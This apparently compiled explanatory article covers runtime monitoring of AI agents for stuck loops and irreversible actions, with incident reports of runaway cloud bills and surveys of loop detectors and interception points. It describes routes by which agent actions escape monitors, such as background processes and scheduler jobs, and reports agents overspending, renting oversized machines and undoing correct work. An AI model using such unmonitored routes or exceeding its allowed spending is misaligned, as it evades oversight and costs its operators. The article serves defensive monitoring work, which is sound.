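# Runtime monitoring of AI agents for loops and irreversible actions

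## How agents run and where a monitor can act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result. People use agents to repair code, answer customers, book travel and move money. Runtime monitoring means watching an agent while it works, and stopping or correcting it before a mistake does much damage. Two kinds of mistake need very different handling. In a stuck loop, the agent keeps acting, often repeating itself, and adds to the bill without getting closer to finishing its task. An irreversible action is one whose effects the agent or its operator cannot undo with the means and authority they have, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Both can result from ordinary error or overreach, without an attacker.

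### One task from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The model produces only text, and a surrounding program, usually called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action outside the model, such as running a command. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

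The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gives an example of this execution cycle. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first outputs a call to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model then calls a tool to read the code and test files, and the harness returns their contents. In the third round, the model edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth output reports the fix and ends the run because it contains no tool call.

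Each round adds to the history that the model receives in the next one. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. A user who types "leave the production database alone" in the first message can't count on the model still having that instruction later, but a check written into the harness works even if the instruction is lost.

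### The points where a supervisor can act

The earliest chance to intervene comes before deployment, when a developer chooses the agent's tools and writes limits into the code. In Anthropic's SDK, a developer can ban a tool or approve only commands of a certain form. Such limits apply only to what the component enforcing them controls. The Codex sandbox, for example, confines its built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to provide their own protection.

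A monitor can next act between the model's output and the tool's execution, when the harness has a complete description of the proposed action but hasn't carried it out. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for attaching rules to agents, places one of its eight interception points here. The others run from the agent's startup, through the messages to and from the model, to its shutdown. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The harness passes the recipient's address to a policy, which returns "deny", so the message isn't sent. A denial doesn't necessarily end the run. In Anthropic's SDK, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed. An agent that keeps trying forbidden variants could get stuck in a loop, so the monitor still needs to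 watch for loops.

Between steps, a supervisor can read the latest result along with everything before it. *AgentTether* (2026), a system for diagnosing and correcting agents, inspects each tool result before the model gets it. It flags repeated calls to the same tool with identical arguments, and can append a correction to the result. A supervisor can also add up time and money over a whole run, or compare thousands of runs across a fleet, but a wider view can lose detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents but could not reliably group them into runs. Without that grouping, forty identical calls by one stuck agent can look much like forty agents each making one sensible call.

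Once an action has taken effect, a monitor can only help repair the damage and explain what happened. Some designs accept a late check to save time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reviews the whole run just before the agent's final reply reaches the user, because checking after every call would add a noticeable delay. This review can block a harmful reply, but it can't undo a file deletion from ten steps earlier.

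These checks work only if the action passes through them, and often it doesn't. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach its effect, and compares them with eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. Five of the paths bypass every arrangement outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned, and another is a job that the agent hands to the system's scheduler. Combining controls outside the kernel doesn't close these paths, because none of the controls lies on them. In test runs that combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway on tool traffic, eight of 15 actions took effect unchecked.

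A control in the kernel could in principle detect nearly everything, but an event such as "open this file" doesn't show which tool or task produced it. The one kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues ran missed eight of the 15 actions because it had no hooks for them. The tests exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the map rests on analysis of the designs. Still, the practical warning holds for mainstream tools. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the checks on tool calls cover functions that the developer defines but skip the built-in shell tool, where a destructive command would probably run.

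### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A component separate from the agent that watches its run for signs of a particular failure | A small program counts how often the agent repeats the same call |
| Gate | A check that must allow an action before the harness carries it out | A policy refuses an email to an outside address |
| Trip wire | A fixed condition that stops or escalates a run when it occurs, whatever the agent's output | The run halts as soon as the agent requests a production password |
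| Budget | An enforced limit on what a run may use up, in steps, tokens (the units of text a model processes), money or possible irreversible loss | The run ends after 50 rounds |
| Miss rate | The share of dangerous actions or real failures that a monitor lets through | A monitor that catches 18 of 20 stuck loops has a miss rate of 10% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless actions or healthy runs that a monitor wrongly flags | A gate that stops 5 of 1,000 harmless commands has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% |

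Product names don't always match these distinctions. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that a developer using its SDK can have a "guardrail" check the user's request before the agent starts or, to save time, while the agent runs. Only the first is a gate, because the second may return its result after the agent has started work.

### Why one alarm cannot serve both failures

A single step is usually not enough to reveal a stuck loop. Careful programmers also run a test twice, so it takes several rounds to distinguish repetition without progress from persistence. Waiting also gives the agent time to recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in agents, describes an agent that typed the departure city into the browser's address bar while searching for flights. It recognised the problem one step later and had resumed the search by step 8. An alarm at the first error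 would have interrupted a run that was about to recover.

In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), nearly all the harm from interventions came at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. A single rollback often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and switch strategy, which triggered further interventions. The paper proposes requiring a minimum number of steps before any intervention. This is sensible for loops, but it is dangerous for deletions because an agent can delete something at its first step.

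Waiting for more evidence can help a monitor detect failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a monitor that accumulates small signs of trouble from step to step with a simpler one that largely ignores past steps, holding both to the same false-alarm limit. Over 1,002 runs with deliberately injected failures, the accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three or fewer steps remained after the failure began, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The agents ran on small models that are now well behind the frontier, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to newer models, but the advantage should still grow with the number of remaining steps because evidence takes time to build up. Many runs end too soon for this to help. In a set of failed runs from another project, 61% ended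 within three steps of the failure's onset, and neither monitor detected any of those failures.

An irreversible action is the extreme case, because intervening after it starts no longer helps. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detection timing, treats a flag raised after the damage as useful only for forensics. *StepSafe* (2026) criticizes the labels used to train safety monitors because they mark a run or a step as unsafe but don't identify the last step at which intervening would still prevent the harm. For a deletion, that point is just before the command runs.

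The two failures call for very different stopping thresholds, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent from the test-fixing task can also reach the customer database, and a supervisor estimates the probability *p* that each step is part of a failure. Stopping a healthy run wastes $2 of somebody's time, stopping a failing one costs nothing, and letting a failing step through costs *L* dollars. Stopping then makes sense when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × 2, or *p* > 2 / (2 + *L*).

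If the suspected failure is a loop, one more round costs perhaps $0.10 and the supervisor can still stop the run afterwards, so it should stop the run now only if the probability of failure is above about 95%. If the step would delete the database at a loss of $50,000, the threshold drops to about 0.004%, or one chance in 25,000. A supervisor that used the 95% threshold for everything would allow a deletion with an estimated 90% chance of being a mistake. If it used the 0.004% threshold for everything, it would halt almost every healthy run the first time a test ran twice.

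A single program could put the right *L* into the formula at each step. It would have to estimate the loss before the action happens, as a gate does, using the proposed command to judge the deletion and the recent history to judge the loop. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail that judges each action before it runs, works this way. One model produces two scores, one for the immediate hazard of the proposed action and one for the risk built up over earlier steps. The case for separate monitors is therefore a case for separate scores, thresholds and moments of decision. Whether the monitors also run as separate programs matters because it affects whether one fault can disable both.

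There is some direct evidence that a gate can prevent damage even after the agent's reasoning has gone wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents by falsely accusing them of errors in correct work, and many responded by undoing it. Adding a gate that withheld destructive calls until the agent cited checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the false accusation. A written instruction to demand evidence cut over-correction by about 69%, so the gate's advantage in that experiment was modest.

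The design also depends on how often each problem arises. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. Separately, 17% of human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, happened because it was slow, hanging or excessive. Irreversible calls are rare enough that a supervisor can check each one slowly and carefully, provided it can identify them. Identifying them is hard. A filter that caught all 8 irreversible calls in a thousand but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 18 alarms, more than half of them false. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because Claude classified the calls and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

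### Which agents need the most watching

In September 2025, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or calls in a person. In its framework, how robust the detection should be depends on three factors.

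Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for an agent that can access financial data or alter critical code, and low for one that summarises text or schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. The report's examples of irreversible actions are payments, deletions and sent messages, though later work draws finer distinctions. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed workflow.

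An agent can be low-risk on one factor and high-risk on another. A scheduling agent has low stakes, but it can't unsend the invitations it sends. The test-fixing agent has a harmless-sounding task, but its shell can run any command the machine permits. The framework gives no weights for settling such cases, so it works better as a list of questions to ask about an agent than as a ranking. Partnership on AI is firmer about layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches every failure. The difference in timing between loops and deletions also supports this layering.

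Each added layer of monitoring costs money. The Partnership on AI report warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who answer its alarms. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar, who also led that report, and Nguyen (2026) divide the cost into storing logs, detecting failures and paying people to review the flags. They recommend monitoring most heavily where the risk is greatest. Their example is Anthropic's filters for policy violations in model outputs, whose computing overhead fell from 23% to about 1% once a light check screened everything and a heavier analysis ran only on what it flagged. Light checks exist for agents too. Dubey's monitor and the code that feeds it take under a millisecond per step, whereas having a second language model review every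 step can cost more than the agent itself.

Srikumar and Nguyen also respond to the objection that developers should confine agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that confinement alone depends on someone being able to predict the failures. That is a fair reply for failures nobody has thought of, but developers can now easily foresee that an agent might delete a production database, and withholding the database password takes less work than running any monitor.

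## Runaway spending and missing stopping limits

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) covered the report in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026), whose company runs its own fleet of agents, retells the incident step by step in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and uses it to argue for hard spending limits.

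### The accounting agent

The company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it direct read and write access to internal billing databases. One record contained a corrupted null value (the marker databases use for a missing entry), and the formatting tool the agent called to handle it failed. The agent kept attempting corrections, each using more paid calls, where a bookkeeper would probably have set the record aside and asked someone. The agent had made over 15,000 paid calls and disrupted live business transactions before anyone caught it.

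The bill averages about $3.33 per call. At that rate, a cap of 100 calls would have ended the run after about $333, less than 1% of the actual bill. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is a little over four per second, or roughly $830 a minute, so the cap would have taken effect within half a minute. If an engineer had received an alert at that moment instead and taken five minutes to open a laptop, the run would have spent about another $4,000.

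A flat cap of 100 calls would cut off legitimate long tasks, which can take hundreds. A limit on attempts per record would suit this job better. After five failed calls, costing about $17, the harness would put the record on a list for a person to review, and the agent would move on to the next one. The operator would still want a limit on total spending for the run, since a thousand corrupted records at $17 each would come to about $17,000.

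Churchill recommends a cumulative budget and a cap on the rate of calls, with the harness checking both before each paid call. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. An instruction to do this relies on the same model that was already retrying, so having the harness count the tool's errors is more dependable.

None of this would have fully protected the ledger, because an agent can write a hundred bad entries in a hundred calls. The $50,000 also doesn't include whatever the disrupted transactions cost. To protect the ledger, Churchill recommends narrowing the agent's access so that it can only propose a correction, which a person or a second check then applies.

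The company had no working limit to halt the run. Churchill calls the loop unconstrained, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the company had set no limit or had set one that didn't count the retries, which is an easy mistake to make.

### Costs that continue between calls

A cap on calls would have done little in a May 2026 incident, when an operator sent an agent to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. Lan Tian (2026) described the incident from inside the network in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours, and the operator asked the community for donations to pay it.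 AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

Such a bill can grow without a loop, because a machine rented with a single request keeps costing money even while the agent is idle. Cross identifies two missing limits, a spending cap and human approval before the agent rented anything. Approval alone would probably have been enough, because a person who saw an order for five 48-processor machines for a hobby project would have questioned it.

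The agent may not have been solely responsible for the loss. Two section headings in Lan Tian's account, "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", suggest that other people on the network goaded the agent. A spending limit would have capped the loss regardless of who caused it.

Such a ceiling is hard to enforce because billing data lags behind spending. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS's activity log records a request to rent a machine or query a model within minutes, while the cost appears in billing data a day later. AWS's automatic budget actions follow the billing system's refresh schedule, so a burst of spending can continue for hours before they take effect.

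An alert on cost might therefore have reached the DN42 operator only after a full day of charges. An alert on the rental request could have arrived minutes after the first machine started. For the accounting agent, even a delay of minutes cost thousands of dollars, so the only fast enough limit was a count in the harness, checked before each call. The harness can keep a running estimate of spending by adding up the listed price of each request, without waiting for the bill.

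### Limits and top-ups

Automatic recharging removes the limit that prepaid credit should impose by stopping calls when the balance reaches zero. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer reports three automatic card recharges and a July bill of $812.47 despite a configured spend limit of $600.

A spending limit blocks the next call when spending reaches the threshold, whereas an automatic top-up charges the card for more credit and lets the call through. If the accounting agent had drawn on a wallet that refilled itself with $50 whenever it ran low, the run would have triggered about a thousand refills, one every three or four seconds, and no call would have failed for lack of funds. The operator can restore a limit by capping the refills. A wallet that starts with $50 and refills at most twice a day can lose no more than $150 in a day.

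The label on a spending setting is weak evidence of whether it actually stops spending. An operator can test this by setting a limit of a dollar or two and checking that the provider refuses the next call after spending reaches it.

A limit is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) described a chief executive whose agent spent $1,000 in one weekend, an amount the executive called "pretty annoying" but not large. A $200 limit would have stopped the agent, and the executive would have had to decide whether the work was worth another $200.

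### Limits that restart inside the loop

An agent's code can have an effect similar to a top-up if one part of the program resets a count before it reaches its threshold. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a code library that supplies the execution cycle, and the main frameworks already offer limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that disabling it may cause an infinite loop. LangGraph, in which developers lay out an agent's work as a graph of steps, has a recursion limit that caps the number of steps in a run. The OpenAI Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it.

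Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that these settings don't remove the danger, because developers omit them, give them ineffective values or attach them to the wrong part of the program. The paper calls the resulting failure an infinite agentic loop, in which execution can keep returning to an earlier point and repeating something costly, such as a model call, with no effective limit.

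A limit attached to the wrong part of a system can fail to stop runaway spending. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and a second model evaluates each draft and sends bad ones back. Each rejection restarts the writer with ten new turns. If the evaluator never accepts a draft, the writer can make 15,000 calls over 1,500 drafts without exceeding its limit, because the limit covers only the turns within each draft and not the loop between the writer and the evaluator.

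A cap on drafts limits the total number of requests, and the maximum is the product of the caps along the path. With at most five drafts, ten turns per draft and three attempts at each call when the service fails, the writer can make up to 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 requests. At the accounting agent's average price, that would cost about $500. A developer who saw only "ten turns" in the settings would underestimate the maximum number of requests by a factor of 15.

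It is simpler to keep one counter for the whole run where no inner step can reset it. Even then, the limit only pauses the run if the surrounding program catches the error for too many turns and restarts the agent.

### Searching code for missing limits

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which looks for such gaps by reading an agent's source code without running it. It first parses the project's Python files and records every loop, model call, tool call, exit and limit, along with each place where the program adds to stored messages or other data. Parsing alone would miss many loops because frameworks hide them. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it later, or declare that one step follows another without writing the call. IAL-Scan therefore includes models of eight frameworks, which translate these declarations into the connections they create when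 the agent runs.

Next, IAL-Scan joins everything into a graph and searches it for groups of points that can all reach one another. Within each group, execution can return to where it started. The search ignores exits at this stage because they affect whether repetition stops, not whether it can happen. IAL-Scan keeps a group only if a run can reach it from the program's entry point and it includes an agent's action, a costly call or data that grows with each round.

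The tool then works out what decides whether the loop continues, which might be a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, since the model may never produce the output needed to exit. A limit counts only if it constrains the repeated path itself, so the ten-turn cap in the writing example wouldn't count. Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main experiment) reads an extract of the code around ambiguous candidates and can discard the ones that look harmless, but it can't add new ones.

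One of the failures that IAL-Scan found is in a planning component of LiteRAG, an open-source project. The component prompts a model for a plan in a loop that runs until a variable named "success" becomes true. If the model's answer is malformed, the parser raises an error, and the program ignores the error and prompts the model again. If the answer parses but the plan fails a later check, the program sets "success" back to false and prompts the model again.

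Both retries are sensible once or twice, because models sometimes produce a malformed answer and then a good one. But nothing counts the attempts, and no timeout or token budget covers them. If the prompt asks for a format that the parser can never accept, the program will keep requesting plans and running up charges until somebody kills it. Something similar happened to the accounting agent, where a failed formatting step led straight to another attempt. Adding a counter to limit the attempts takes only a few lines, but it has to start before the outermost loop, or each rejected plan will reset it.

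In a larger project, bisheng, the loop continues for as long as the model keeps returning tool calls. The code contains a break statement, but it exits only the inner loop over the tool calls, so the outer loop continues. Each web search also adds two messages to the history, which the program sends back to the model in full.

Long loops become disproportionately expensive when the model rereads a growing history each round. If the history starts at *h* tokens and each round adds *a*, the model reads *nh* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total over *n* rounds. With a starting history of 2,000 tokens and 500 more per round, the total is about 2.7 million tokens for 100 rounds and 252 million for 1,000. Ten times as many rounds therefore cost about 94 times as much, before any discount for repeated text. If the accounting agent's history grew in this way, its early calls were cheaper than the average,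 and a cap of 100 calls would have kept the bill well below $333.

### How often the limits are missing

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories, choosing working applications over tutorials and frameworks. Code analysis found 340 possible failures in 264 projects, and a language model filter cut these to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed every alert by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that the tool had failed to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

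| Pattern | Confirmed failures | How the loop continues |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 17 | An error or a rejected output sends execution back to the model |
| Tool calls | 16 | The program goes on as long as the model requests tools |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | Agents keep answering each other with no cap on turns |
| Workflow cycles | 9 | One step in a workflow leads back to an earlier one |
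| Messages fed back in | 7 | A generated message sets off the same processing again |
| Delegation and evaluation | 5 | One agent hands work to another, or an evaluator returns it |

In 65 of the 68 cases, the likely result was a large bill and a model service too busy to answer other requests. LangGraph and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, account for 45 of the failures. Judging whether they are riskier than the other frameworks would require knowing how many of the 6,549 projects use each one.

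The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the sample, which is encouraging if the tool finds most of the failures. The reviewers confirmed the failures by inspecting code, which shows that these programs could run out of control but not how often any of them has.

It is harder to estimate how many failures IAL-Scan missed. Hou and colleagues gave the same task to Codex and to a plain language model that read one file at a time. They then checked 239 places that only these two tools had flagged, and found seven real failures. The two tools also miss failures. Of the 68 known failures, Codex found 50 and the plain model found 23. If the tools find unknown failures at about the same rate as known ones, IAL-Scan missed perhaps seven to ten in the projects they searched.

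However, they searched for misses only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not in the other 6,285, where the tool's first stage had found nothing. A handwritten loop in an unusual style would be hard for the tool to recognise, and a project with only that kind of loop would never have entered the comparison. The true miss rate could therefore be much higher than seven in 75.

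The filter is another weak point. In three runs over the same 340 candidates, its alerts covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, they covered 41. The researchers need the filter because they are sorting through thousands of projects. A developer with one project doesn't need it, because the 264 projects averaged 1.3 candidates each, and reading one or two loops by hand takes less time than deciding whether to trust a model's verdict on them.

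A developer without IAL-Scan could ask a coding agent to look for the same fault. In the comparison, Codex used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan, raised 140 alerts and hit a timeout or error in 75 of the 264 projects. The researchers allowed it only three minutes per project, and it would probably do better with more time and a newer model.

Hou and colleagues want frameworks to set default budgets, carry them across every connection that can lead back to a model or tool, and warn developers about loops without a limit. They advise developers to set a turn limit on every run, caps and timeouts on every retry, and a maximum size for the message history. The advice about defaults seems the most valuable, because a missing strong limit was a cause in all 68 cases and a default protects developers who never think to set a limit themselves.

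### Loops that only a run reveals

Even a perfect version of IAL-Scan would leave many loops for runtime monitors to catch. It checks code before deployment, covers only Python projects in eight frameworks, and deliberately excludes loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the agent's actions. For example, an agent limited to 50 turns can use them all rewording the same search. Its code passes the check because the limit covers that path, but the operator still pays for 50 useless turns.

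A limit can still allow unaffordable spending. A cap of 10,000 calls would have stopped the accounting agent, at a cost of about $33,000. Lowering the cap helps until it cuts off healthy runs, and no single cap suits both an agent that is stuck after five calls and one that needs 300 to finish a difficult repair. To stop the first at its sixth call without interrupting the second, a monitor has to compare what the agent is doing now with what it has already done.

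## Detecting an agent that repeats itself or makes no progress

The simplest loop detector records the agent's steps and looks for matches among the latest ones. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, includes one called the "stuck detector". It is on by default and can halt a run when it finds one of five patterns in the steps since the user's last message.

### The five patterns in OpenHands

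| Pattern | Documented threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 times | The agent opens the same empty file again and again |
| Same action, error | 3 times | A command keeps failing because a program isn't installed |
| Monologue | 3 messages in a row | The agent keeps announcing that it will start, without calling a tool |
| Alternation | 6 cycles | The agent switches a setting on, then off, then on again |
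| Context-window errors | No number given | The history is still too long for the model after the harness trims it |

OpenHands compares actions by the tool's name, the content of the call and the "thought", a short explanation that the model writes alongside the call. It compares results by tool and content, errors by error message, and messages by text and sender. It ignores event IDs, timestamps and metrics, as well as the model's longer reasoning and the security rating stored with each action. Including the thought makes the detector easy to evade by accident, because an agent that runs one command four times with four different explanations produces four different actions.

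The source code is more exact than the documentation, and in places the two differ. In a version from mid-2025, OpenHands counts a monologue only if the three messages are identical and no tool result comes between them. Alternation takes six steps in total, or three rounds of two actions. The context-window rule applies only after the harness has trimmed the history ten times, including at least twice in a row. The current OpenHands toolkit lets developers change the first four thresholds. An operator who relies on a particular threshold should test it with a scripted loop, as in the documentation's example, where an agent runs the same `ls` command five times.

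The thresholds come from experience. In November 2025, the contributor CLFutureX (2025) proposed a rule for models that request several tools in one reply, a case the existing rules don't handle properly. A maintainer asked for a log of a real loop of this kind and couldn't recall any reports of one. The maintainer explained that every existing rule came from loops that had really happened, and that the best models "hardly get stuck anymore".

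Weaker models still repeat themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its test runs. In one of those runs, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a command line three times. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may therefore need the detector more than before.

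### Ten steps by hand

Suppose an agent has to upload a sales report to a company's server, and its run goes like this (the example is invented).

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open report.csv | The file's contents |
| 2 | Upload report.csv | Error: timed out |
| 3 | Upload report.csv | Error: timed out |
| 4 | Check the server's status | "Online" |
| 5 | Upload report.csv | Error: timed out |
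| 6 | Check the server's status | "Online" |
| 7 | Search the manual for "upload limit" | No results |
| 8 | Search the manual for "upload limit" | No results |
| 9 | Search the manual for "upload limit" | No results |
| 10 | Search the manual for "upload limit" | No results |

After step 3 the agent has made the same error twice, one short of the threshold. The status check at step 4 breaks the streak, so the error at step 5 starts a new one. Steps 3 to 6 alternate between uploading and checking, but only for two rounds, and the mid-2025 code requires three. The agent then starts searching the manual. Its fourth identical search, at step 10, completes the first pattern, and OpenHands ends the run with the status "stuck". Six of the ten steps (3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10) only repeated an earlier call and got the same answer.

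If the agent changes one argument each time it repeats a call, such as the timeout on an upload or a word in a search, no two calls match. The action rules then never fire, and only a turn limit or a budget will end the run.

The detector also starts over after each user message. That makes sense in a chat, where a reply probably tells the agent something new. But if a script sends "continue" as a user message after every third step, the count of identical pairs never reaches four. The mid-2025 code avoided this in unattended runs by searching the whole history.

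### What counts as the same step

Other detectors look further back than the current streak. A sliding-window rule raises an alarm when one step appears too often among the most recent ones, even with other steps in between. If *x*ᵢ is the signature of step *i*, meaning whatever the detector compares, the rule fires at step *t* when some signature *s* satisfies

#{ *i* : *t* − *w* < *i* ≤ *t* and *xᵢ* = *s* } > *k*

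where *w* is the length of the window and *k* the number of appearances it tolerates. The file *loop_detection.go*, from the Crush coding agent, sets *w* to 10 and *k* to 5, and builds the signature from the tool, its input and its result. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which fires at the third identical call among the last 20 and doesn't consider results.

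Streak rules also vary. AG2's *LoopDetector*, part of a framework for multi-agent systems, requires three identical calls in a row. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) requires five, and a single changed argument ends the streak. *DeLoop* (2026), which uses repeated actions as a training signal, has the strictest definition. It labels a step as looping if the same call returned the same result at any earlier point in the run.

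The table applies these rules to the upload run and to a healthy one. In the healthy run, somebody has started a long software build and asked the agent to report when the build finishes. The agent checks once a minute, and each check returns "running".

| Detector | What has to match | Threshold | First alarm, upload run | First alarm, healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeLoop* | Call and result | One earlier match | Step 3 | 2nd check |
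| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | Call | 3 in the last 20 | Step 5 | 3rd check |
| AG2 | Call | 3 in a row | Step 9 | 3rd check |
| OpenHands | Call, thought and result | 4 in a row | Step 10 | 4th check |
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Call | 5 in a row | None | 5th check |
| *loop_detection.go* | Call and result | More than 5 in the last 10 | None | 10th check |

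Every rule that stops the stuck agent also interrupts the healthy one, and the two rules with the highest thresholds interrupt only the healthy one. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the two agents' records look alike. The healthy agent is waiting for a build that will finish, whereas the stuck agent keeps looking up a manual entry that doesn't exist. Only someone who knows the tools can build that difference into the detector.

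OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, a feature of a toolkit for building agents on many companies' models, lets developers specify for each tool which repeated calls count as a loop. They can exempt a status check, or choose which inputs to compare so that calls differing only in their timestamps still count as repeats. An exempted tool needs its own limit, or the agent will keep checking a build that has already crashed. It may be simpler to give the agent a tool that waits for the build to end and returns once, so it doesn't need to check repeatedly.

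Comparing results can prevent false alarms when the results change. If each check returned a higher percentage, the OpenHands rules as now documented would not raise an alarm, because the four results would differ. AG2 still would, and so would the mid-2025 OpenHands code, which compared the results of shell commands only by the command and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. A rule that ignores results can also raise false alarms during ordinary repair work. An agent may run the same test three times and edit the code between runs. The three calls are identical, but repeating the test is sensible because the code has changed.

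*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) handles that case by comparing state-action pairs. The state consists of facts about the environment, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, and excludes the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. When the agent proposes an action it has already carried out twice in the same state, the router intercepts it before it runs. Of these rules, this one comes closest to testing for progress, but somebody has to choose the state fields for each environment, which is easier in a game with rooms and objects than on a company's network.

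False alarms happen in deployed products too. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked for an internet address in binary. The address contains a run of more than 80 zeros, which Cursor's detector flagged as a "repeating response pattern", cutting off the answer. Switching models didn't help, but putting the digits in a code block did. Cursor's support staff agreed that it looked like a false positive.

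### Comparing what steps mean

To catch reworded searches, a monitor has to judge what they mean, usually by asking another model. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define a step loop as an agent repeating earlier steps "without justification". Their system, AgentScope, first turns the run into a graph that describes each step's purpose, action and outcome. A language model then checks for each type of failure separately, reading the relevant steps and deciding whether the agent has broken a stated rule.

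No exact rule can decide whether a repeated step is "without justification", so that takes judgment. A judge reading the upload run could see that all four searches were for the same fact in the same manual, and one reading the build checks could see a reason to wait. But the judge can be wrong. AgentScope identified the step responsible for a failure in 25% to 78% of 126 runs from automatically generated agent systems, but in only 22% to 34% of 58 runs from hand-built ones. Those figures cover all ten of its failure types, so its accuracy on loops alone may be higher or lower. This accuracy is high enough to help an engineer reading logs afterwards, but too low to let the system halt runs on its own.

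A monitor can make fewer model calls by running a fixed rule first and asking a model for a judgement only when the rule fires. *CANDID* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its rule compares each proposed action with recent ones coarsely, so two clicks a few pixels apart can count as the same. If the rule fires, the model that runs the agent looks at the task, the screen and the recent steps and decides whether the agent is in a loop. This second stage can clear a false alarm like the one about the build, but it can't catch a loop that the rule missed. A looser rule would miss fewer loops, and each extra false trigger would add one model call rather than halt the run.

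### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, tried two ways of checking an agent's reasoning for loops, drift and stalling. The first, an observer, is a language model that reads the agent's last three steps after every second step. It classifies them as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and may add a sentence of guidance to the agent's prompt. The second, a probe, is a small statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The probe needs no extra model call, and Khan and Khan measured no added running time.

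Both the agent and the observer were Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. In the main experiment, the agent worked through six tasks, with three runs each under three conditions (no companion, observer and probe). Two tasks were philosophical puzzles that invite repetition, two were open-ended, and two had a clear deliverable, such as choosing a database. All six were written reasoning exercises, so the study tests whether a monitor can reduce repetitive thinking, not whether it can stop repeated tool calls.

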